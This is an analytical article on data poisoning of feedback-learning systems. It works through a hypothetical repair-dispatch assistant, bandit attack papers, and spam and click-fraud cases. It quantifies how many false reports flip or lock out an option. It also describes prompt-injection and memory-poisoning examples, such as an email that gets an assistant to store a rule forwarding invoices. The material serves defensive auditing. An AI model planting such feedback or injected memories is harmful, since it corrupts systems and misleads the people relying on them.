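# Data poisoning of systems that learn from outcomes outsiders can influence, and limits on what untrusted feedback can change

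## Systems that learn from outcomes, and how outsiders reach them

Data poisoning means supplying false or selected data to a system that learns, so that it learns what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places it in the training stage, when an adversary inserts or alters some of the samples from which the model learns. Other attacks, such as altering inputs to make the model misclassify them, come after training, when the model is in use. This division fits a model that is trained once and then left alone better than it fits the many systems that keep adjusting while in use. A news site shows more of whichever headline got the clicks, a mail filter lowers a sender's standing after complaints, and a chatbot's makers retrain it on users' ratings. Training never stops for these systems, and much of their training data comes from strangers.

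A system that learns from outcomes runs a learning loop, in which it acts, observes an outcome and changes its later behaviour accordingly. The outcome is a recorded result, such as a click, a rating, a complaint or a judge's verdict. If the system records clicks on an article, for example, it can't tell whether readers enjoyed it. Anyone who can influence the record can steer what the system learns, even without privileged access to the system.

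### A repair assistant that learns from tenants

A hypothetical letting company manages several hundred flats and uses a software assistant to handle repairs. When a tenant complains of a leaking tap, the assistant sends contractor A or contractor B. A few days later it asks the tenant how the job went and records "fixed" (1) or "not fixed" (0). These reports help determine whom to send next time and how closely to check each contractor's invoices. The company pays top-tier contractors' invoices without review.

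Suppose A really fixes 80 percent of its jobs and B fixes 60 percent. B, the attacker, wants to get more of the work and wants nobody to read its invoices.

A source is the person, account, channel or tool that an outcome or claim comes from. The tenants' accounts are the sources of the repair reports, and the contractors are the sources of the invoices. The company has to treat the tenants as untrusted sources, meaning it cannot assume their reports are honest. B may have friends among the tenants, offer them a discount for a favorable report, or control a few accounts itself. B can also mislead an honest tenant with a quick patch that stops the leak for a week. The tenant truthfully answers "fixed", and the tap drips again after the record has closed. This comes close to what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker plants a sample but does not control its label.

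### Three kinds of learner

The choice between A and B is a bandit problem. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns only from the reward of the arm it picked. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out differently. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) treats each reward as a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm tries to maximize its total reward. One application it describes, which is almost the same as the letting company's situation, is a crowdsourcing platform that decides which worker gets which task and records a reward of 1 when the work is good enough.

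The company learns nothing about how A would have done on a job it gave to B, so it has to try both contractors now and then. Choosing an arm to gain information, rather than because it looks best, is called exploration. A bandit's losses are usually measured by regret, which is the reward it would have earned by always choosing the best arm, minus the true average reward of the arms it actually chose. Sending 100 jobs to B instead of A adds 20 repairs to the company's regret. Regret is calculated from true success rates rather than reported ones, so if B arranges for 90 percent of its tenants to answer "fixed", the company's figures improve while its regret grows by 0.2 with every job that B gets.

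A trust-tier system uses the same reports differently. It scores each source's record and compares the score with thresholds to set the source's trust tier, a level of permission or reduced review that the source can gain or lose. The letting company might review every invoice from a contractor whose score is under 0.9 and none from a contractor above it. The contractors don't compete for the higher tier, so both can hold it at once. Errors are also more serious than in a bandit, which sends a mediocre plumber when it wrongly favours B. A tier system that wrongly promotes B may pay for visits that never took place.

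Language-model systems can learn from outsiders through ratings or stored notes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rated higher, and some of those ratings may be false. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on such preference data. Other systems leave the model unchanged but store notes on past tasks, which the model reads before the next one. If the repair assistant stores the note "A failed twice at Mill Road", that note may affect its choices for months, whether or not A failed.

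In practice, systems can mix these kinds of feedback. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial bandit that sends each request to one of ten language models, observes a reward and updates only that model's estimate. The reward combines a quality score with deductions for cost, delay and technical failures. In live use, the quality score may come from an automatic check, another model acting as judge, or user feedback. The default weights are 1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay. A user who gives the worst possible rating instead of the best therefore lowers the reward by 1.0, while cost and delay together can change it by at most 0.7.

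An operator can close this channel by not updating the router after its initial training, which Bao and colleagues do on prompts for which they know every model's score. Their leaderboard result comes from a router frozen in this way, so it doesn't show how the updating version would perform if users gave false feedback.

### Two ways to update an estimate

A bandit or a tier system needs a rule for turning a stream of reports into one number per contractor. The most obvious is the running average, which weights all past reports equally. When report number n arrives:

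new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose B has 20 reports, 12 of them "fixed", so its estimate is 0.60. The next tenant answers "fixed". The gap between this outcome and the old estimate is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The rule raises the estimate by one twenty-first of that gap, to 0.619, which is 13/21, the new share of "fixed" reports.

The fixed-rate rule replaces 1/n with a constant, the learning rate:

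new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the same report takes B from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.64. A "not fixed" would have taken it to 0.54. The length of B's record plays no part in this, and over time that becomes the main difference between the rules:

| B's record before the new report | Running average after one more "fixed" | Fixed rate of 0.1 after one more "fixed" |
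|---|---|---|
| 5 reports, 3 "fixed" | 0.667 | 0.64 |
| 20 reports, 12 "fixed" | 0.619 | 0.64 |
| 200 reports, 120 "fixed" | 0.602 | 0.64 |

(The table assumes that the fixed-rate estimate also stands at 0.60 before the new report, whatever the order in which the earlier ones came.)

Under the running average, each report changes a newcomer's estimate a lot but barely changes the estimate of someone with a long record. Under the fixed-rate rule, the estimate stays equally easy to move however many reports have come in, because each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. The latest seven reports together therefore carry a little more than half the weight.

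Engineers often choose the fixed rate because contractors change, and a company that averages over ten years will be slow to notice that A has lost its best plumber. But false reports can move a fixed-rate estimate just as quickly as a real change can. The fixed rate also helps after an attack, because honest reports will wash out a burst of false ones as long as they keep arriving, whereas a running average keeps the false reports at full weight until somebody removes them. The learning rate limits how much one report can change the estimate, but not how much a long run of reports can.

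### How a bandit chooses an arm

An epsilon-greedy bandit usually picks the arm with the highest estimate, but in a small share of rounds, called epsilon, it picks an arm at random. If epsilon is 10 percent and A has the higher estimate, A gets all the greedy jobs and half of the random ones, or about 95 of every 100 jobs, and B gets the other 5. Many versions reduce epsilon as they gather more data.

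An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit does not roll dice. It adds to each arm's estimate a bonus for uncertainty, large when the arm has few reports and shrinking as they accumulate, and then picks the arm with the highest total. So an arm gets its turn either because it has done well or because the algorithm knows little about it. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n the number of reports on the arm. Over 1,000 jobs, let A have an average of 0.80 from 200 reports and B an average of 0.60 from 20. A's bonus is 0.26 and its total 1.06; B's bonus is 0.83 and its total 1.43. The next job goes to B, despite its worse record. (Totals above 1 do no harm, since only their order counts.)

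Both rules are sensible when reports are honest, but attackers can exploit both when some reports are false. Exploration keeps giving B jobs while its estimate is below A's, and each job allows another report. Once false complaints have pushed A's estimate below B's, A gets few jobs and therefore few honest reports to correct the estimate.

The textbook's basic guarantees don't cover this situation, because their proofs assume that each arm's rewards are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption justifies even a drastic rule, which alternates between A and B until the plausible range for one lies wholly below the plausible range for the other, then drops the lower one permanently. The dropped contractor is almost certainly the worse one. But a report that B has bought is not a draw from the distribution of B's repairs, so the proof no longer rules out permanently dropping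 A even if A is better. Other models let an adversary set the rewards, with or without limits on how much it can change, and they lead to different algorithms.

### Poisoning, injection, tampering and drift

Contractor B can mislead the assistant entirely through the normal learning path. The tenant's account exists, the visit took place, the answer is one of the two the form allows, and the assistant applies its update rule correctly. The only fault is that the report does not match the state of the tap, so a validity check on any single report would pass it.

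Prompt injection is a different attack, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes as input that alters a language model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. B might hide an instruction to approve payment in the notes field of an invoice. That would be a single injection, an attack that works through one malicious item, and a reviewer who opened the invoice could identify the offending words. A bought "fixed" contains no instruction and has almost no effect alone, because it only slightly shifts a number that later decisions depend on. Slow poisoning is an attack that spreads a falsehood over many such small contributions, each plausible by itself.

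The security organisation OWASP also separates the two. Its current list ranks prompt injection first and has a separate entry for data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). However, the two overlap when an assistant stores experience. If hidden text in an invoice gets the assistant to save a false note about A, that one injected item keeps affecting the assistant long after the conversation has ended. OWASP's list for AI agents has an entry for this attack, and the software vendor Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* describes persistence across sessions and restarts as a defining property of the attack.

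Tampering bypasses the loop, as when an intruder opens the database and changes B's score from 0.60 to 0.95 without supplying any outcome. NIST leaves attacks on the platform a model runs on to traditional cybersecurity. Access controls and audit logs are the proper tools against such attacks, but they do little against B, because B's tenants have permission to file reports.

Much of the theory of attacks on bandits assumes an adversary with more access than B but less than the intruder. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places its adversary between the world and the algorithm. She sees which arm the bandit chose and what reward it earned, then alters the reward before the algorithm receives it. The paper argues that this can happen in large distributed systems, when one component joins rewards to choices or passes both to another. B is weaker because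 it influences only some of the tenants, and a tenant can answer only 0 or 1, whereas the paper's adversary can subtract any amount from the reward.

Outsiders can also influence parts of the loop other than the reward. Some bandits use context, which is information about the case at hand, such as the type of fault. For these bandits, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* sorts earlier research into reward poisoning, context poisoning (the attacker changes the description of the case) and action poisoning (the attacker changes the algorithm's choice). A friendly tenant poisons the context by describing a dripping tap as a burst pipe, so that B earns credit for a hard job. It is action poisoning if B's van turns up at an address to which the assistant had sent A.

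Honest drift involves no attacker. If A's best plumber retires and its success rate falls from 80 to 65 percent, the reports get worse, and the system should follow them. But B's friends could produce the same reports while A worked as well as ever, and no calculation on those reports alone can tell the two cases apart. The company needs other evidence, such as an inspector who checks the taps.

### What the attacker wants

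NIST would classify B's attack as an integrity violation, in which the system still runs but produces results that suit the adversary. The adversary can get a bad option or source favoured, or get a good one avoided or blocked. Jun and colleagues give examples of both. By manipulating rewards, an attacker could feed readers of one political camp the articles that reinforce or convert their opinions, or keep an important article from certain readers. In a clinical trial that uses a bandit algorithm to assign patients to treatments, the attacker could funnel most of them towards one treatment.

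In a bandit with two arms, raising one arm's estimate has nearly the same effect as lowering the other's, because the choice depends only on how the two estimates compare. A false "not fixed" report about A helps B as surely as a false "fixed" report about B. The attacker described by Jun and colleagues relies entirely on lowering the rewards of the other arms and never changes the reward of the arm she wants chosen. The total amount by which she changes the rewards grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

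In the tier system, false complaints about A may drop it from the top tier, but they don't raise B's score, and B still needs a good record of its own before its invoices can skip review. B can still benefit from A's demotion, because A's invoices go back into the review queue, which delays A's payments and occupies staff who might have looked closely at B's invoices.

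## Listing the outcomes that outsiders can steer

The letting company can't protect its assistant until it knows which records change the assistant's behaviour. Tenants' reports are the obvious ones. Suppose a contractor's estimate or trust score also depends on invoice disputes, repeat bookings, and a language model's assessment of the photographs the contractor uploads after a job. An auditor who looked only at the feedback form would miss all three. It is safer to start from the values the system stores and work out who can change them.

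### The audit, step by step

1. List every stored value that affects a later decision, including estimates, scores, tiers, saved notes and the weights of any model the company retrains. The repair assistant stores a success estimate, a trust score and a tier for each contractor, plus its notes on past jobs.

2. For each value, find every signal that changes it. Read the update code as well as the documentation, because some defaults may appear only in the code. If the assistant records "fixed" whenever a tenant hasn't answered within a week, then silence is a signal too, and B gains from every tenant who ignores the question.

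3. Ask who can write each signal, and who can keep it out of the record. B might offer an angry tenant a refund if she files no report. Every report on file is then true, but together they flatter B.

4. Ask whether the same people choose what they rate. A tenant rates whichever contractor the assistant sent. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study a chatbot user with more freedom, who picks the question and votes on the answer but cannot write the answer herself. She can still word the question so that the model is likely to produce a statement she wants to reward.

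5. Work out what one more record costs in money and effort. A limit of one report per account does little if one person can open ten accounts.

6. Note how late the signal arrives, and what the system will have done by then. A dispute that takes six weeks cannot stop a payment that went out after two. A quick signal has the opposite fault, since a tenant who answers on the third day can't know about a patch that fails on the tenth.

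7. Look for something independent that could confirm the signal. A tenant's thank-you note does not confirm the same tenant's "fixed", whereas an inspector who turns on the tap can.

For the repair assistant, the answers might look like this:

| Signal | Who can write it | Do they choose what they rate? | Cost of one more | Delay | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's report | Any tenant with a repair; B, through discounts | Not the contractor, but a tenant can invent a fault | One call-out | Days | Inspector's visit |
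| Invoice dispute | Staff who review invoices; tenants who share the bill | Yes, they pick the invoice | A few minutes | Weeks | Price list; the parts supplier's records |
| Repeat booking | Any tenant | Yes, they name the contractor | One request | Months | Booking log, if it shows the fault |
| Model's verdict on photographs | The contractor, who takes them | Yes, the contractor picks the pictures | Almost nothing | Minutes | Inspector's own photographs |

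The photographs deserve attention first because B takes them. It can send a picture of a different tap, or of the right tap a minute after wiping it dry. The model can then judge the picture correctly and still record a repair that never happened. A list of who has write access would not include B, since the model belongs to the company and its verdict goes straight into the company's database. The verdict also arrives before any tenant has answered.

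Invoice disputes are unlikely to reveal overcharging by a top-tier contractor, because nobody reads its invoices. This outcome otherwise looks the safest, since the company's own staff raise most disputes. If the score treats an undisputed invoice as a good result, B's record stays clean after its promotion almost regardless of what it charges. The company can avoid this by counting only invoices that somebody reviewed.

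Repeat bookings are ambiguous unless the booking log records both the fault and the contractor. A tenant may ask for B again because she liked the work, or because the tap is dripping again and she wants B to finish the job.

### How much control an attacker has over the record

People who can influence the same signal may differ greatly in what they can do to it. Those who can alter genuine feedback have the most control, as the adversary does in Jun and colleagues' attack. To do this at the letting company, an attacker would need access to the feedback between the tenants' form and the database, which B doesn't have.

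An attacker with less control can add fabricated but valid records, such as reports from invented tenants about visits that never took place. This attack is harder because the honest reports remain unchanged. Suppose A has 40 reports, 32 of them "fixed", for an average of 0.80, and B's average is 0.60. An attacker who can alter records puts A below B by changing nine of A's "fixed" reports to "not fixed", which lowers A's average to 23 out of 40, or 0.575. An attacker who can only add records needs 14 false "not fixed" reports, which lower the average to 32 out of 54, or 0.593.

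An attacker has still less control when it behaves strategically in real interactions. Every record then comes from a job that took place, and the attacker influences how the job goes or what the tenant says about it. B does this when it offers discounts for favourable reports. It could also work carefully on small jobs to build up a record before overcharging on a large one. The chatbot user whom Hillel and colleagues describe is similarly limited, since she can vote only on answers the model gave. B can't get a report on its own work without a job, so the assistant's choices limit how fast B can act.

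The least direct power an outsider can have is to place content where a trusted tool will later find and report it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, gives the attacker only this power. The attacker can add text once to the result of a single tool call, for instance to a document that the assistant opens, but cannot change the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool results.

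This order ranks outcomes by how much control outsiders have over the record, and ranking them by harm might give a different order. If an assistant stores a planted sentence as a standing rule, that sentence may do more damage than a dozen false ratings.

### Why fabricated records are more realistic than altered ones

Most research on attacking bandits has assumed that attackers can alter feedback. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that real attackers rarely can. On a restaurant platform, an attacker can register some fake accounts and post reviews, but can't keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. Click fraud in online advertising also adds false clicks without changing real ones.

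The older models also often let the attacker change a reward by any amount. A site that collects ratings of one to five stars would reject or flag a rating of minus forty. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep every fake record within the range the system accepts, and they limit how many the attacker can add.

Adding records gives an attacker more freedom in one respect than altering them. The adversary in the older models can change only the reward of the arm the bandit has just picked, whereas a fake account can review any restaurant at any time, including one the platform hasn't recommended for weeks. The bandit in Zeng and colleagues' model also counts each fake record as a genuine trial, so for a UCB bandit, a fake bad result both lowers the arm's average and shrinks its uncertainty bonus. Comparatively few such records can be enough to turn the bandit away from that arm.

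The argument fits an open review site better than the letting company. If the company issues a number for each job and accepts one report per number, B can't simply invent reports. It has to win real jobs or find tenants who will invent faults. Zeng and colleagues can't say how much a rule like this helps, because their bandit accepts every record without filtering or auditing and their model leaves out user identities. They list both as limitations.

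### Outcomes that only look internal

Some outcomes have names that suggest the system established them itself, such as "task completed" or "harm detected". If the assistant marks a job complete after reading the contractor's closing message, the company's own software writes the entry, but the entry depends on B's sentence "replaced washer, tested, no leak". A "harm detected" flag exposes A in the same way if the assistant raises it whenever a tenant's message mentions water damage.

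The auditor can find such outcomes by asking whether someone outside the company could change the entry without any change to the tap. If so, the author of the message belongs in the table's "who can write it" column, even though the software makes the entry. The author also belongs in that column for any score or summary the system later computes from the entry, so the company needs to keep a record of where those came from as well.

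Saved notes can be especially hard to trace. Yang and colleagues describe an email containing the false claim that a user wants her outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the assistant accepts and stores the claim, it may forward every later invoice, and an auditor who opened the memory would see what looked like an ordinary user preference.

Email marketing has a version of this problem without an attacker. A sender counts an email as opened when the recipient's mail program fetches a tiny tracking image. In August 2021, Apple's Mail Privacy Protection began loading these images through Apple's servers, whether or not anyone read the message. Zeta Global's *Apple MPP User Guide*, written for users of its marketing software, warns that false opens could decide A/B tests and set off other automatic actions. In an A/B test, a sender tries two versions of an email on part of a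 list and sends the winner to the rest.

Removing the false opens was also difficult. According to Zeta Global, most of the industry filtered out opens that carried the generic label Apple's software uses to identify itself, which also removed some real ones. In April 2022 Zeta Global switched to a regularly updated list of Apple's server addresses.

### Documented cases

Automated clicks distort email tests in a similar way. Security software follows the links in incoming email to look for threats, and each visit registers as a click. Mailchimp's *Unmasking Bot Clicks in Email Marketing Analytics* reports that, in internal testing, basic detection attributed roughly one click in five to bots, and that the share can approach half when third-party data is added. GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026* puts the figure at 56 percent, based on more than 105 million newsletter clicks. Both companies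 offer their own bot detection, and Mailchimp's figure more than doubles depending on the method, so the true share is uncertain, though it seems safe to say it is large.

It is less clear whether these bot clicks often make the wrong version win an A/B test. In Mailchimp's illustration, readers prefer version A, but version B wins on bot clicks because it went to corporate addresses with strict security software. Mailchimp doesn't name a test where this happened. A random split of a large list would give both versions about the same number of such addresses, so the risk should be greatest with small lists and non-random splits.

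Spammers have manipulated spam filters that learn from users' votes. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes caused the system to label spam as legitimate, so the spammers' machines could keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. Banning votes from new accounts would not have solved this problem, because the spammers had taken over existing accounts.

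Spammers have tried the same tactic on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers try this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because he doesn't say how far any attempt moved the filter.

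The idea also occurs to senders with ordinary delivery problems. Word to the Wise, which advises companies on sending email, recalls a client who thought of opening hundreds or thousands of webmail accounts, mailing them all and clicking "not spam" on every message. The plan had some logic, since some webmail providers use those clicks when deciding whether to let a sender back into the inbox.

Attackers also use negative feedback. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also shows a post from a black-market forum about using Google to eliminate a competitor.

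An investigator can't assume that whoever gains from false feedback also arranged it. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers inflated the popularity of legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished. Contractor B, for example, might plant obviously fake "fixed" reports for contractor A, hoping that the letting company will conclude A bought them and strike A off.

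## How much false feedback turns a bandit

Suppose contractor A has 200 reports, 120 of them "fixed", for an average of 0.60, and contractor B has an average of 0.50. Forty false "not fixed" reports about A lower its average to 120 out of 240, the same as B's. One more lowers it to 120 out of 241, or 0.498. If the assistant picks the contractor with the higher running average, the next job goes to B.

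The same sum works for any pair of contractors:

false reports needed to draw level = A's reports × (A's average − B's average) / (B's average − lowest possible report)

The lowest possible report here is 0, so the formula gives 200 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 40. One more report puts A behind.

| A's honest reports, 60 percent "fixed" | False reports that put A behind if B stands at 0.50 | If B stands at 0.10 |
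|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 101 |
| 200 | 41 | 1,001 |
| 2,000 | 401 | 10,001 |

The last column shows how much the bottom of the scale matters. False reports can pull A's average towards 0 but not below it, because 0 is the lowest possible score. If B's average is close to 0, attackers promoting B need a great many false reports to make A look worse.

An early attack takes fewer false complaints partly because A's record is still short. Honest tenants also keep adding reports that offset the false ones. While A leads, an epsilon-greedy assistant that makes 10 percent of its choices at random sends A about 95 of every 100 jobs, and about 57 of those tenants report "fixed". B's friends would have to add 19 false complaints per 100 jobs to hold the average of the new reports at 0.50 (57 out of 114). If they add only ten, the new reports average 0.54 and A never falls behind.

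Once A has fallen behind, it gets only 5 of every 100 jobs, and about three of the five tenants report "fixed". One false complaint per 100 jobs is then enough to hold the share of "fixed" among A's new reports at 0.50. Keeping A behind therefore takes about one nineteenth as many false complaints as holding back a contractor who still leads.

### Why the effect lasts

An attacker who stops at 41 false reports gains very little, since one honest "fixed" brings A level with B again. Suppose B's friends file 80 instead. A's average drops to 120 out of 280, or 0.43, which is 20 repairs short of B's 0.50. Each false complaint adds half a repair to that gap, and each honest report closes it by a tenth of a repair on average. It therefore takes five honest reports to cancel one false one, and 200 more honest reports to bring A level.

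If A still received 95 of every 100 jobs, it would collect those reports within about 210 jobs. At 5 of every 100, it needs about 4,000. B does poor work throughout, but the honest reports on B only confirm its 0.50, and the assistant learns nothing about A from them.

Recovery is even slower when exploration shrinks over time. If the chance of a random choice at job t is 2/t, A gets only two or three jobs on average between job 1,000 and job 10,000, so the system has little chance to correct for the false reports.

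These sums assume running averages. Under a fixed learning rate, A's few honest reports would wash out the false ones sooner.

### The 2018 result on altered rewards

In 2018, Jun and colleagues gave the first general proof of this effect, for the adversary who alters rewards before they reach the algorithm. They define the attack cost as the total size of the changes over all rounds. Turning one "fixed" into "not fixed" adds 1 to it, and lowering a reward by 0.1 adds 0.1. The attack succeeds if the share of rounds in which the bandit picks the attacker's target approaches 1 as the number of rounds T grows.

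The simplest version assumes the attacker knows the true averages. Whenever the bandit picks A, she subtracts slightly more than the gap between A and B, say 0.11, from the reward. She doesn't change B's rewards. A's rewards now average 0.49, so the problem looks like an ordinary one in which B is the best arm.

The attacker needs little false feedback because an efficient bandit algorithm tries an inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds, and she falsifies feedback only in those rounds. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of a million is 13.8, so a hundred times as many jobs increases the amount of false feedback she needs by only about half.

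A real attacker doesn't know the true averages. She could guess a constant and always subtract it, but Jun and colleagues show that this works only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the target and any other arm. Their own attack uses the rewards seen so far. Each time the bandit picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that arm's average below the target's, with a safety margin for chance errors. The margin shrinks as the target collects more rewards.

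In the paper's simulation of an epsilon-greedy bandit with two arms, the attack made the bandit choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. A UCB bandit under attack chose the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Much of the total change to the UCB bandit's feedback came near the beginning, when a few large changes lowered the better arm's average for a long time.

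The proof relies on the attacker's freedom to change a reward by any amount, and Jun and colleagues left bounded rewards to later work.

### Why praise costs more than complaints

Jun and colleagues reject raising B's rewards instead of lowering A's, because the total change would keep growing in proportion to the number of jobs. The attacker would have to alter the reward whenever the bandit picked B, and a successful attack makes it pick B almost every time. Adding 0.11 to each of B's rewards over 10,000 jobs would change the rewards by about 1,100 in total.

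An attacker who can only add reports has the same difficulty. If B really fixes half its jobs, its friends must add one false "fixed" for every four honest reports to hold its average at A's level of 0.60. That is 2,500 false reports over 10,000 jobs.

Early on, a little false praise can still be enough to change the choice. If B has only 20 reports, 10 of them "fixed", six false "fixed" reports raise it to 16 out of 26, or 0.62, which puts it ahead of A. But B then gets the jobs, and honest reports of its poor work lower the estimate. After about five honest reports, B is behind again.

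Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, worked out how much an attacker can gain without altering the best arm's rewards. Each arm in their model is a business that wants as many customers as possible. It can alter its own rewards, up to a total budget, but not anyone else's. A restaurant that gives discounts for good ratings fits this description, and so does B when it offers its customers a discount for a favourable report.

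They prove that regret under UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling is at most of the order of max(budget, K log T), where K is the number of arms. (Thompson sampling draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.) For UCB, the expected number of times the bandit picks an inferior arm is at most

max(3 × budget / gap, 81σ² × log T / gap²) + 3

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and is 0.5 for yes/no reports. With a gap of 0.10 and a million jobs, a budget large enough to falsify 2,000 reports gets B at most about 60,000 jobs, or 6 percent. This is a loose ceiling, since it already allows B about 28,000 jobs with no manipulation at all. Still, the number of jobs B can win grows only in proportion to what it spends. In the attack of Jun and colleagues, a budget of the order of log T buys nearly every round.

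The difference depends entirely on whether the attacker can make the best arm look worse. Feng and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds even if a single adversary controls every arm except the best one and can raise or lower their rewards. A letting company that can check only some of its reports therefore has good reason to start with complaints about the contractor who currently looks best, at least where the reports decide who gets the work.

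Feng and colleagues also found that an arm facing UCB cannot do better than using its whole budget the first time the bandit picks it. B can't do this with yes/no reports, because each one can add only a little false praise. But the result suggests that a contractor's first few reports deserve more suspicion than later ones.

### How fabricated complaints shut an arm out

Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can only add fake records, and they measure the size of an attack in two ways. The first is the number of fake records, and the second is the sum of the distances between each fake reward and its arm's true average. A false "not fixed" about A, whose true average is 0.60, adds 1 to the first measure and 0.60 to the second.

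They show that an attacker can lower an arm's estimated reward far enough that a UCB bandit stops trying it for a very long time. The UCB bonus in their paper is 3σ√(log t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of records on the arm. For yes/no reports, this is 1.5√(log t / n). Because t keeps rising, an arm's bonus slowly grows while the bandit isn't trying it, and eventually the bandit tries it again.

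False complaints, which also count towards n, delay that moment. Suppose B's average stays at 0.50. A can't get another turn until its bonus has grown to fill the gap between its average and 0.50. Solving for t gives

earliest round = exp(n × (gap / 1.5)²)

For A's original 200 reports, 120 of them "fixed", the formula gives:

| False "not fixed" reports | A's average afterwards | Earliest round in which A can get another turn |
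|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.498 | Almost at once |
| 200 | 0.300 | About 1,200 |
| 250 | 0.267 | About 54,000 |
| 300 | 0.240 | About 3.3 million |

After the first 200 reports, every 50 more multiply the earliest round by more than 40. So 41 false reports are enough to change the ranking, but under UCB it takes a few hundred to make the change effectively permanent.

The suppression lemma of Zeng and colleagues is a more careful version of this calculation. If

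A's average ≤ B's average − 2β − 3σδ₀

then, with high probability, UCB doesn't choose A again until at least round exp(n × δ₀²). Here β allows for the chance that B's average so far is too flattering, and it shrinks as B's reports accumulate. The attacker chooses δ₀, which sets how far down to push A. To keep A out until round T, n has to reach log T / δ₀², so the number of fake records again grows with the logarithm of T.

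A more general lemma covers any algorithm that gives a trailing arm only a limited number of further trials, including Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration. The attacker has to outweigh the honest reports A already has plus all those it will still collect, so the attacker needs fewer fake records when the algorithm gives a trailing arm fewer further trials.

An attacker can mix better reports in with the worst possible ones if the average stays low enough, but then needs more reports. If one false report in five says "fixed", for example, B's friends need 67 reports instead of 40 to bring A level with B. An operator who looks only for accounts that always complain could miss such a mixture.

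### How low the fake rewards must go

In their proof, Zeng and colleagues assume that the lowest permitted reward is no higher than the target's true average minus 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where β(1) is the allowance for error after a single report. At the settings of their main experiment, the lowest reward must be at least 5.7 below the target's average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

They offer a weaker condition, which has to hold only at the moment of the attack and uses the target's record up to then. Yes/no reports can meet it, but only after a long wait. With two contractors, B at 0.50 and δ₀ at 0.2, B would need more than 900 reports of its own before the lemma applied. The margins in the proof are cautious, so an attack could well succeed earlier, as the simpler calculation above suggests. But the guarantee covers fewer real rating systems than the phrase "bounded fake feedback"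 might imply.

Other attacks have the same limit. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who can't change the rewards but can secretly replace the chosen arm with another. In the repair example, she would send a third, worse contractor to the jobs that the assistant gave to A, and A would get the blame. This again takes only about log T swaps. But if B is the worst contractor available, there is nobody worse to send in A's place, and Liu and Lai prove that no attack of this type can succeed with only about log T swaps.

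Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, found much the same for algorithms designed to cope with arbitrary rewards. Their attacker gives every arm except the target the worst permitted score. If the target's own scores always stay clear of the worst, this is enough, and the total change to the scores over T rounds grows like √T for a typical algorithm. If the target may already score worst, the attacker must also improve its score, and the total grows like T^(3/4). Leaving constants aside, the totals for a million rounds are about 1,000 and 32,000. An algorithm with lower regret also takes less change to attack, because it abandons the seemingly bad arms sooner.

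*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of this limit. The bandit in the paper starts with a log of past results, as when the letting company loads old repair reports into a new assistant. The attacker can add fake records to the log but can do nothing after the launch. If the target's true average is well above the lowest reward, about K log T fake records are enough. If it is at or very near the lowest reward, the attacker needs about T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). In that second case, with two contractors, yes/no reports and a million jobs, the leading term of the paper's formula comes to about 59,000 fake records.

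In that difficult case, the attack that needs the fewest records uses about two thirds of them to praise the target. Complaints alone can't succeed, because no arm can look worse than one already at the bottom. There must be enough praise to keep its effect as honest reports arrive after the launch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* connects this to real sellers, who often promote their own products rather than attack others. It cites researchers who saw Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

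### Spreading the false reports out

A site might notice 300 complaints about one contractor in an afternoon, so Zeng and colleagues also study an attacker who can add only small batches and must wait between them. They prove that this attack needs the same order of false feedback as adding everything at once.

Waiting between batches adds little to the attacker's work because each batch lowers A's average and shrinks its bonus enough to keep the bandit from trying A until the next batch arrives. No honest reports come in to undo the damage, so the attacker never has to replace the earlier records and needs the same total as before, spread over different dates. This doesn't settle whether an operator can still detect the change by testing whether A's reports are consistent with one another.

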